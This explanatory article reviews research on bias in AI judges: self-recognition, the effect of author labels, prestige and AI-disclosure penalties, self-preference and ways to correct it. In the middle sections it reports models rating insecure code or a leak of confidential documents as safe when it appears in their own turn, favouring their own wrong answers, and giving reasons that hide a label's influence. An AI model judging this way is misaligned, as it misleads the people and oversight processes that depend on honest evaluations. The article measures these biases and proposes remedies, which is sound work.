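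Recent models aren't especially good at recognizing their own work. Opus 5.5 traced 84% of its own texts to Anthropic, compared with at least 99% of those by the three older Claude models. Gemini 4 Argon traced 87% of its own texts to Google, its lowest score for any Google model. Fable 5.2 did better than both, tracing 97% of Opus 5.5's texts and 100% of Gemini 4 Argon's to the right company.

A model can still pick out its own texts by recognizing its lab, depending on the rival. Suppose Opus 5.5 claimed as its own every text that it traced to Anthropic. It would claim 84% of its own texts and reject about 99% of those from OpenAI and Google, for a balanced accuracy of about 91%. But it would also claim at least 89% of Kimi K3's texts, so its balanced accuracy against that model would be at most 47%. Against Claude Fable 5.1, it would be about 43%. Desai and colleagues didn't ask the models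 whether a text was their own, so their experiment doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would reason this way.

### What a judge can be expected to know today

The best current models can nearly always tell whether a person or a model wrote a text. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 97% of fully AI-written texts as AI prose, and only one of 9,687 texts by people. It flagged 81% of texts in which a model had written or reworked the prose from a person's ideas.

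Suppose Marta Kovač asks Claude, GPT and Gemini for a newspaper article about leaking water mains, deletes the names and has Fable 5.2 rank the three. She should assume that Fable 5.2 can tell which lab's model wrote each article, even if the articles are short. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the right lab for all 29 of these labs' texts under 500 words. Asking for the articles in another language wouldn't help her much, because Opus 5.5 still named the right lab for 98% of the three biggest labs' op-eds in seven other languages, including Bulgarian and Japanese.

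If she adds an article by Kimi K3, the judge will probably mistake it for another by Claude. If all the articles come from recent versions of Claude, the judge will have little idea which version wrote which. If she submits short Python functions instead, the available evidence suggests that a judge will notice which is longer and better documented, and may draw the wrong conclusion about which model wrote it. Fable 5.2 might do better than the models in the code experiments, but neither of these studies tested it on code.

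Kovač shouldn't be reassured if the judge reports low confidence. Fable 5.2 reported a confidence below 50% for 771 of the 973 texts from the three biggest labs, yet it named the right lab for all but two of those 771. Its stated confidence covered the whole answer, including the exact version, which it usually got wrong, but a judge can favour a lab's texts without identifying the version.

In all of these experiments, the models were asked who had written the text. A judge scoring an article may not try to identify the author, or may respond to the style without attributing it to any lab.

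## Do AI judges change their verdict when told who wrote the text?

Experiments on AI judges can keep a text the same and change only the label saying who wrote it, as Huber and colleagues did with their finance paper. Any consistent difference in the scores is then the bonus b from the earlier model.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports one of the largest tests of this kind. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, once without a source and nine times with different source labels, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

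Without labels, average agreement was above 90% whichever model had written the statements. It fell for all four judges when the label said "a person from China". Across all topics, DeepSeek's agreement fell most, by 6.2 percentage points, although DeepSeek is a Chinese model. The label had a larger effect on statements about politics and international relations:

| Judge | Change in agreement with the label "a person from China" |
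|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

DeepSeek's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. On the war in Gaza, the same label raised DeepSeek's agreement by 1.2 points. Because the effect changes direction with the topic, adding a fixed number of points would not correct for it.

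The names of AI models can also affect AI judges' votes. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten blog posts, then choose the best post for each title. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without labels, 11% with correct labels and 51% when they carried Claude's name. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without labels, 60% with correct labels and 18% when they carried Gemini's name.

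Saraf and colleagues conclude from one set of false labels that judges favoured whatever they believed was their own. But in their data, Gemini favoured its own posts when it believed Claude had written them, which contradicts that conclusion. The reputations attached to the names explain the results better. The sizes of these shifts are rough because the study used only ten titles.

### Work falsely labelled as the judge's own

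To separate self-preference from reputation, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used labels that named no model. The judges rated sets of 20 story ingredients, such as a character or an event. Models had picked each set from the same list of 200 sentences, so the wording couldn't reveal which model had made the selection.

Ten judges each received 40 pairs of selections. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one by another model, and the judge had scored the two nearly equally when they were unlabeled. The researchers presented every selection sometimes as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model", and collected 4,800 ratings.

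Scores were 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale with the "own" label, and it hardly mattered whether the label was true. The judges' own selections averaged 4.92 with this label, and other models' selections averaged 4.91. All ten judges scored work higher with the "own" label than with the other one, but they differed in whether they raised one score or lowered the other:

| Judge | Change with "your own" | Change with "another language model" | Gap between the labels |
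|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |

Compared with its scores for unlabeled text, Claude gave higher scores to text labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 gave lower scores to text labeled as another model's. The two would be about equally biased in a ranking, where only the gap between a judge's scores for its own text and for other models' text matters.

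The effect was smaller when Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

In Germani and Spitale's experiment, by contrast, three of the four models agreed less with statements when told that they had written them, whether or not this was true. Unlike the other experiment, this one compared the "own" label with no label, and several of the models agreed less on many topics when shown any source. It also measured agreement with political opinions rather than judgments of quality.

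### Actions that appear in the judge's own turn

An experimenter can also attribute work to a model without saying so, by placing it in one of the model's turns in a chat, which the model would normally have written. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used this method to test ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the neutral version, the user presented a piece of code or another action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other version, the same action appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

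The models tended to rate actions in their own turns as safer and more correct. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after reading malicious instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when the leak was in its own turn. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

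Telling the models explicitly who had written the code had little effect on their scores, and much less than the code's position in the conversation. Average scores with "you wrote this" and "another model wrote this" were typically within half a point of each other on a scale from 0 to 10, or 5% of the range. Chae and colleagues also found a small effect from a stated label, 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or 7% of the range.

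The leniency mostly benefited bad work. When GPT-5 rated its own programming solutions in a new conversation, a working solution got a higher rating than a failing one in 99% of possible pairs. This fell to 92% when the solution was in its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the solution in a single reply. GPT-5 could evidently detect its mistakes, since it did so in a new conversation.

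The effect often disappeared when the code in the model's turn came from another model, so position alone doesn't explain it. Khullar and colleagues infer that the models somehow recognize their own answers. But in some tests, including 200 scenarios about scam emails and similar hazards, the judges were also lenient with actions they hadn't written. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

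### Famous and obscure authors

Several groups have tested whether AI reviewers favour prestigious authors, as human reviewers do. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) made 8,910 versions of 330 economics papers by changing the authors' names or institutions, or removing the names. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 rated papers significantly higher when they carried the names of leading male economists or elite institutions than when they were anonymous. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not favour famous authors.

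In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) showed nine models 252 machine learning papers with authors at strong or weak universities. Most comparisons were ties. On papers that ICLR had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the strong university the higher rating 25% of the time and the weak one 7% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%. Most models also favoured senior researchers over undergraduates, and all of them favoured authors with 100 top publications over authors with none. Differences between male and female authors were smaller and did not consistently favour either.

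The researchers also calculated "soft" ratings, which average a model's possible scores, weighted by probability. With these, the strong university won 69% of one small model's comparisons instead of 4%. They describe this as hidden bias, but a difference of 0.01 points counts as a win, so the 69% doesn't measure the size of the bias. Effects on decisions are more informative. QwQ 32B, one of the more biased models, changed 21.4% of rejections to acceptances when shown a strong university and 17.5% when shown a weak one.

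*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini about ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The study gave the papers invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities. Listing a little-known university lowered quality scores by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. It also raised the rate of recommended rejections from 6.7% to 7.2%.

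Showing any name seemed to reduce rejections by 1.7 percentage points. But only 500 of the 80,500 recommendations were blind, so the difference amounts to eight or nine rejections among them and could be chance. With the names deleted, the model could still identify who had really written six of the ten papers, so the researchers altered titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no effect of prestige. Two open-weight models wrote 9,900 reviews of 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Qwen2.5-VL gave an average score of 7.44 out of 10 when the papers listed prestigious institutions, 7.38 when they listed obscure ones and 7.43 when they listed none. Pixtral Large's averages were 7.13, 7.08 and 7.11, in the same order.

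This result is only mildly reassuring, because these models also gave nearly the same scores to good and bad papers, which left little room for bias to show. When they read the text without figures, their average scores were between 7.0 and 7.2 both for papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected and for those they had clearly accepted. The human averages for these groups were 3.4 and 6.8.

### Papers that disclose the use of AI

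ICLR now requires authors to state how they used AI, so an AI reviewer may read a statement about other AI systems. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) changed only this statement in 150 submissions to the 2027 conference and collected 23,652 reviews. Five of their six reviewers were language models. The sixth, Jev, gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

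The table shows how ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 changed compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI:

| Reviewer | AI polished the writing | AI agent ran the research, authors checked it | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
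| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Jev, most likely rating | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |

All six reviewers significantly penalized papers that AI had supposedly produced alone. Only Argon, Sonnet and Jev significantly penalized papers for using an agent, and none penalized help with writing. So if Marta Kovač had disclosed using a chatbot to correct her English, it probably would not have lowered her ratings. If she had disclosed that an agent analysed the pressure readings, Argon would probably have given her a lower rating.

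A half-point difference can change many decisions. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27% of papers, disclosing the agent raised the share of previously accepted papers that Argon rejected by 16 percentage points, compared with a second review without the disclosure. Newer models aren't reliably less biased, since Argon was Google's newest model in the test and penalized the agent more than Google's older models did.

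These reviewers lowered the rating without checking the code or data, though a reviewer might reasonably trust an agent's experiments less. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences consider requiring the statement without showing it to the AI reviewer.

### Can a judge ignore the label?

Instructions to be fair do not seem to reduce bias reliably. Howell and colleagues recommend blinding instead, citing research on other high-stakes decisions in which such instructions reduced bias only superficially or inconsistently.

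Having the model write a review before it gives a rating may reduce the penalty. In the disclosure experiment, this reduced Argon's penalty for the agent from 0.48 to 0.32 points, and Flash's penalty for a paper produced entirely by AI from 4.12 to 0.51. But it slightly increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's penalty for such papers.

A label can influence an AI judge without appearing in the judge's stated reasons. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two texts in 100 pairs of answers to questions and 100 pairs of stories. People had written all the texts, but the researchers added labels such as "human author" and "large language model", then swapped them. The judges chose the first text more often when it had the human label than when it had the language model label, by 4 to 6 percentage points for the answers and 16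 to 22 points for the stories. With so few pairs, the smallest differences could be chance. The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels and instead referred to qualities such as clarity and completeness.

### Do labels affect AI judges more than people?

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 models to choose which passage better fitted a given style. The passages came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and from GPT-4's attempts at 30 of those styles.

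| | GPT-4 chosen, correct labels | GPT-4 chosen, no labels | GPT-4 chosen, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47.8% | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 29.8% | 49.4% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3 points. The models shifted by a similar amount when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame wasn't the main reason. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's texts against Queneau's, and their choices shifted by 25.8 points across 17,596 judgments.

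One of the exercises forbids the letter "e". GPT-4's version used it nine times, but the models still chose that version in 23 of 36 runs when it was labeled as human-written, compared with 11 of 38 when the label was correct. GPT-4o mini praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose this version less often when they thought a person had written it.

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that labels saying who wrote a comment affected people more than AI judges. In the study, 505 people rated the logic of online comments on a 5-point scale. Comments with fallacies averaged 3.35 when labelled as written by a person, 2.53 when labelled as written by AI and 2.40 without a label. Labels made no clear difference to ratings of sound comments. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and their scores did not differ significantly between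 any two labels.

The models in this experiment were mostly newer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also the judge whose choices between stories shifted by 22 points in *The Silent Judge*. Labels may have more influence on judgments of literary style, which is largely a matter of taste, than on judgments of fallacies, which are definite errors. Nahar and colleagues also asked for ratings instead of a choice between two texts. In the experiment with blog posts, labels changed the models' votes by up to 50 percentage points but their ratings by no more than 12.

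Label effects may also shrink when judges can declare a tie, as most models did with Chen and Xiao's résumés. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges saw two identical summaries with different labels and could choose neither, which they did about 98% of the time.

Prestige seems to affect AI reviewers less than people, although nobody has tested both on the same papers with the same names. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, human reviewers' rejections fell from 65% to 23% when a Nobel laureate's name replaced an unknown author's. GPT-4o mini's rejections fell by half a percentage point when the university was more prestigious. However, a Nobel prize is a much stronger cue than a university, and GPT-4o mini was judging published papers that it rarely rejected under any name. A closer comparison is with Cosyne, where showing names widened the gap between top-20 and lower-ranked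 institutions by 0.25 points out of 10. For Alharbi's two models, the difference between prestigious and obscure institutions was 0.05 or 0.06.

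## Does hiding the source stop an AI judge from favouring its own output?

Suppose an AI judge compares 100 pairs of unlabelled answers, each including one of its own, and picks its own 73 times. If its answers were better in 73 of the pairs, it may have judged every pair correctly. Self-preference is a bias only where it exceeds what the quality of the judge's answers justifies, so measuring it requires a separate standard of quality.

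Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used people's votes as the standard. They took conversations from the website Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers by two unnamed models, and had eight models judge the same answers. Their measure is

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred the other)

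GPT-4 had the highest bias of the eight. It agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but 42.5% of the votes for other models' answers, a difference of 52 percentage points.

A perfect judge could score just as badly. Suppose GPT-4's answer really was better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and voters chose the worse answer 8% of the time. Voters would prefer the other model's answer in 122 pairs and be wrong about 76 of them. A perfect judge would agree with voters on only 46 of those 122 pairs (38%), but on 874 of the 878 pairs where they preferred GPT-4's answer (99.5%), for a measured bias of 0.62. These proportions are realistic, since voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the actual pairs. When one model is much stronger than its rivals, a high score on this measure could come from either the judge's bias or the voters' mistakes.

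A judge's bias can also be measured against other judges' rankings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a panel of models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answers higher than the rest of the panel did. The apparent size of the effect depended on the measure. Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores more than any judge except Gemini Flash, but its answers were so weak that it still preferred them in only 30.2% of comparisons, so counting wins alone would have hidden its bias. But the panel can be wrong. If only one judge's answer gives the correct dose of a drug and the other judges miss this, that judge is right to rank its answer higher than they do.

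Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, avoided both problems by using questions with known answers. Five open-weight models answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of around 4,200 words, and gave a short reason for each choice. A judge then read the passage, the question and two models' answers, and chose which answer was correct. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs with exactly one right answer, showed each pair in both orders, and dropped any verdict that changed with the order. Self-preference counts as harmful here when the judge picks its own wrong answer over the other model's right one.

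DeepSeek-V3's verdicts gave it a 73% win rate against the other models, but its true rate was 66%. The weaker models' verdicts gave them win rates below their true ones. The three larger models were better judges overall, but their accuracy dropped more sharply on questions they had answered wrongly.

### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng suspected that judges favour their own answers partly because they recognize them. In a separate conversation, they asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Among the pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, recognizing that answer correlated with preferring it, with a coefficient of 0.63.

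The correlation doesn't show which causes which. Davidson and colleagues earlier found that models tend to identify whichever answer they judge best as their own. A judge that still judges its wrong answer to be correct would then both prefer it and claim to have written it, even if it didn't recognise the style.

To test for a cause, Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Both self-recognition and harmful self-preference fell. The table shows the results for four further judges that they tested:

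| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer, original | After two synonyms | Recognized its own answer, original | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The new words didn't seem to make the answers worse. Thirty people compared 500 original answers with their edited versions, and their 2,500 judgments showed no difference in quality. The same edits changed a judge's preferences much less when it compared two other models' answers.

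Surprisingly, two words had an effect, though a small one. Kimi-K2 still chose its own wrong answer in about two thirds of cases. The recognition theory does not easily explain Mistral-Small's results, because the model hardly ever identified its own answers but still chose its own wrong ones about as often as Kimi-K2 did.

Mahbub and Feng also had a model restyle short programs without changing what the programs did. The judges' accuracy rose or stayed level against all six rival models, but changes in accuracy didn't always match changes in self-recognition. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on programs it had got wrong rose from 23% to 55%, while its self-recognition went from 13.6% to 14.3%. The samples were probably tiny, since 5 and 12 correct answers out of 22 would round to those accuracies.

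Disguising a judge's answers can also make its judgments less accurate. Over all pairs with only one right answer, swapping in synonyms raised accuracy for six of the nine judges but lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 2.8 percentage points, so DeepSeek-V3 must have stopped choosing some of its own right answers. A strong model's answers are usually the better ones, so it can lose more accuracy when it stops favouring them.

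### When the judge rewrites the rival answer

Mahbub and Feng had each AI judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers read as if the judge had written them. Self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. If a familiar style caused self-preference, giving both answers the same style should have removed it.

Their explanation is that judges can recognize and favour an answer because of its opinion as well as its style. Once the styles match, the opinion is the main difference left, and the judge picks the answer it agrees with. They call this "shared belief".

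Mahbub and Feng conclude that nobody can eliminate self-preference completely, because the judge's verdict would have to be independent of what it believes is correct. Suppose one model attributes an overnight pressure drop in a water main to a leak, and a rival model attributes it to a faulty sensor. If the first model then judges the two explanations, it will probably still conclude that there is a leak. Rewording every sentence wouldn't prevent this, because one explanation must still say "leak" and the other "sensor" for there to be anything to judge.

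The judge may also have weakened the rival's argument when paraphrasing it, since it was restating the case for an answer it had rejected. The human raters checked only the quality of the synonyms, so their check doesn't rule this out.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to separate the effect of style from the effect of belief. They paired the judge's chosen option with a reason written by the rival, and the rival's option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when they had written the reason for it. The weaker judges became more likely to stick with their own wrong option when a rival had written the reason for it. Mahbub and Feng take the first result as evidence that strong models favour their own writing even when it supports an option they had not originally chosen.

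A simpler explanation fits both results. Strong models write better reasons, and judges of all kinds find better reasons more convincing. A strong judge would then follow its own reasons and a weak judge its rival's, even if neither recognized who wrote them. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they didn't control for persuasiveness.

### Hard questions

A judge can make harmful choices only on questions it has answered wrongly. It probably finds those questions difficult, so it might pick a wrong answer to them no matter who wrote it.

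Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They kept the right answer in the pair the same and calculated

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer)

If the judge is only confused, the two probabilities should be about equal. Any excess comes from something about the judge's own answer.

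They repeated four earlier studies of self-preference in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, they found only 10.4% of the self-preference that the earlier studies had measured. In half of the experiments, it was no longer statistically significant.

On the reading questions that Mahbub and Feng used, Qwen2.5-7B had a 30.0% probability of choosing its own wrong answer, 6.5 points lower than for other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B also favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. Only Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own, by 6.5 points out of an original 35.3%. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test DeepSeek-V3 as a judge on this task, although it had been one of the clearest cases of harmful self-preference.

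The 10.4% average covers many small models, and the figure varies greatly with model size. The next table shows six sizes of Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval, a collection of requests with no single right answer. Three other AI models therefore decided which answer in each pair was worse.

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
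| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model chose almost at random, though the uncorrected figures make it look the most biased. The largest model seldom chose its own answer when it was worse, but about half of that probability was specific to its own answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, large models also had a substantial excess after correction. It was 23.3 of 65.4 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and 19.3 of 62.0 for Qwen2.5 72B. So 10.4% is probably too low for today's much stronger judges, though nobody has run this test on them.

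The method depends on finding a fair substitute for the judge's answer. For GPT-4's news summaries, which Panickssery and colleagues had used to show self-preference, the excess was about −18 and −23 points on two sets of articles. These negative figures may not mean that GPT-4 was biased against itself, because the substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Those models may have written better summaries than GPT-4 while still losing to the third summary in the comparison.

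To check for this kind of mismatch, Roytburg and colleagues tried using only substitutes from models of similar ability, and then only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Both gave similar results, with larger margins of error. Asking judges to reason step by step first, which an earlier study had recommended, didn't reliably help. On maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B's excess was 9.4 points without reasoning and 18.9 points with it.

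Even a judge with no excess self-preference can give its own model an unfair advantage. Suppose the judge and a rival model answer 200 questions, where the judge alone got 100 right and the rival alone got the other 100 right. The judge evaluates answers more accurately on the questions it got right, so it picks its own answer on 95 of those and on 35 of the ones it got wrong. It therefore awards itself 130 wins when it deserved 100. It would have been just as lenient towards any other model that made the same mistakes, but its own model is certain to have made them.

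Whether this counts as self-preference depends partly on the definition. Roytburg and colleagues use the term only when a model favours its own answer over an equally bad one. That is the right definition for studying whether models recognize and reward themselves, but anyone using a model to rank itself against others has reason to worry about all 30 of those undeserved wins.

### Predictable text

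Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour their own text because they find it predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | everything before it))

Here p is the probability the model gave each token based on the preceding tokens. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Low perplexity means the text was easy for the model to predict. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because the model writes by choosing likely tokens.

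Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, for six of their eight judges. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than human voters did. Given the same difference in perplexity, these four chose other models' answers about as often as their own.

If this is right, a judge's bonus goes to any text that resembles its own, such as Kimi K3's when Claude is the judge.

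This evidence leaves out GPT-4, which had by far the strongest bias, because its perplexities weren't available. The four judges that fit the theory, including Vicuna and Koala, were small models from 2023. Wataoka and colleagues later tested several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also favoured predictable answers more than people did. But the Llama models didn't write any of the answers in that test, so it couldn't show whether predictability explains self-preference.

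The synonym experiment fits this theory as well as it fits recognition. Replacing two words with less expected ones makes a text harder to predict, and researchers studying AI text detection have found that this effect is largest for the model that wrote the text. We'd therefore expect a judge to react more to edits in its own answer than to edits in other models' answers, as Mahbub and Feng found, even if it couldn't tell who wrote either.

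The paraphrase experiment is harder to explain by predictability. Self-preference rose when the judge rewrote the rival's answer in its own words, even though the rewrite should have made that answer more predictable to the judge and so reduced self-preference. Predictability also depends on content, since a model that believes in the leak will give the word "sensor" a low probability however well the sentence flows. But if predictability reflects belief as well as style, it is no longer much of an alternative to Mahbub and Feng's explanation.

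### A taste for documented code

Barkhordar and Thapa separated self-preference from quality by having several models judge the same code. In each pair of solutions to a Python problem, one was by model X and one by model Y. Both models judged the pair without labels, and so did a third model, Z. The combined self-preference of X and Y is

Δ = P(X's solution chosen | X judges) − P(X's solution chosen | Y judges)

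If X's solutions really are better, both judges should choose them more often, and this shared preference cancels out when the judges are compared. Z's verdicts help show which judge causes any remaining difference.

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly preferred its own solutions, and only against DeepSeek-V3. In that pairing, Claude chose its own solutions 75.2% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 chose Claude's 64.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third judge, chose them 63.4%. The effect was just as large when both solutions passed the tests or both failed, so Claude wasn't simply better at spotting working code.

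Claude's preference for its own code seems to have been mostly a preference for documentation. When only one solution had a docstring (a note explaining what the code does), Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. It also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when judging Gemini's code against DeepSeek's, where neither solution was its own. Claude showed no self-preference against Gemini, which also documents its code. Barkhordar and Thapa had told the judges to disregard comments and formatting, but the instruction evidently didn't work.

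Other judges' tastes worked against them. DeepSeek-V3 writes short code without much explanation, and it preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

Barkhordar and Thapa then removed what Claude seemed to be reacting to. A program deleted docstrings, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes), renamed local variables v_0, v_1 and so on, and standardized the layout. The code passed the same tests as before. Claude chose its own solution 47.8% of the time, against 48.9% for Gemini. The combined self-preference fell from 11.0 points to 4.3 and was no longer significant.

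A trained classifier still correctly identified which author wrote the stripped code in 93% to 96% of GPT-5's pairs and 58% to 83% of the others. So rewriting can remove a bias without hiding the source from every detector, as long as it removes the features the judge rewards.

The 4.3-point difference is too uncertain to treat as zero, especially since 72 of the 257 pairs were identical after this rewriting and were excluded. The solutions were also short, and Claude Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models.

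Documentation can be part of the merit of code, as clear writing can be in a paper. Claude's preference for documentation was a bias here only because the instructions said to ignore comments. A company that wanted readable code could reasonably keep the comments in and accept that Claude's solutions would score higher.

### Correcting the scores instead of the text

Instead of rewriting the text, researchers can show evaluators the original and correct the results afterwards. Arena, which supplied the votes for Wataoka and colleagues under an earlier name, has done this for human voters since 2024. Its visitors vote before they see the models' names, but they can see which answer is longer and which has more headings and bold type.

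LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method. The site gives each model a strength, β, and estimates the strengths from millions of votes with a standard formula for ranking players from the results of their matches. The correction adds a term for style:

log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γ × z

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers. For length, z is the difference in token counts divided by their total, then rescaled, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a big difference and 500 against 520 as a small one. The weight γ measures how much voters reward length. With length accounted for, β should reflect everything else.

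Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headings and bold type each had a weight of at most 0.031. In the corrected ranking, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th.

The correction for style may also remove some merit. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer and often better, and the formula can't separate the effect of the reasoning on votes from the effect of the length. LMSYS acknowledges this and says that settling it would require randomized trials. An experiment like the one with economics papers, where editors changed only the writing, avoids this problem.

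A correction also covers only the features someone has thought to measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the correction in April 2025, and Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking. The weights also don't transfer between tasks. LMArena went back to uncorrected scores for its search rankings in August 2025 because style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

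Arena has found something like self-preference in its human voters. The site sometimes interrupts a visitor's chat to have them vote between two competing replies. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported in May 2026 that models had an advantage in these votes if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Visitors may have preferred a style they were used to, or already liked that company's models. Arena added a term to the formula to cancel the advantage.

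The same could be done for an AI judge by adding a term κ for its own answers:

log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γ × z + κ × own

Here "own" is 1 if A is the judge's answer, −1 if B is, and 0 if neither is. The judge's own model appears in exactly the pairs where "own" isn't zero, so with only one judge, a high κ would produce the same verdicts as a high β for that model. Telling them apart requires at least one other judge or a set of known answers.

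In Barkhordar and Thapa's data, Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's at odds of about 3.0 to 1, and Gemini chose Claude's over DeepSeek's at about 1.7 to 1. If Gemini is a fair judge, κ is the logarithm of 3.0/1.7, or about 0.56, and subtracting it from Claude's log-odds makes them match Gemini's. If Gemini undervalues documentation, this correction is too large.

Unlike rewriting, this correction doesn't depend on the cause of the self-preference. It would also subtract any advantage that comes from a belief the judge and the writer share, provided the other judges don't hold it too. But it corrects only averages, so it may put Claude in the right place in a ranking, but it doesn't identify which of Claude's individual verdicts were wrong. Rewriting suits someone who has to act on each verdict, such as a programmer deciding which solution to use.

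### How much can blinding and rewriting achieve?

Nearly all the self-preference in these experiments appeared without labels, so hiding the source doesn't stop it. Rewriting the output does more because it can reduce a judge's preference for its own habits, such as Claude Haiku's preference for docstrings.

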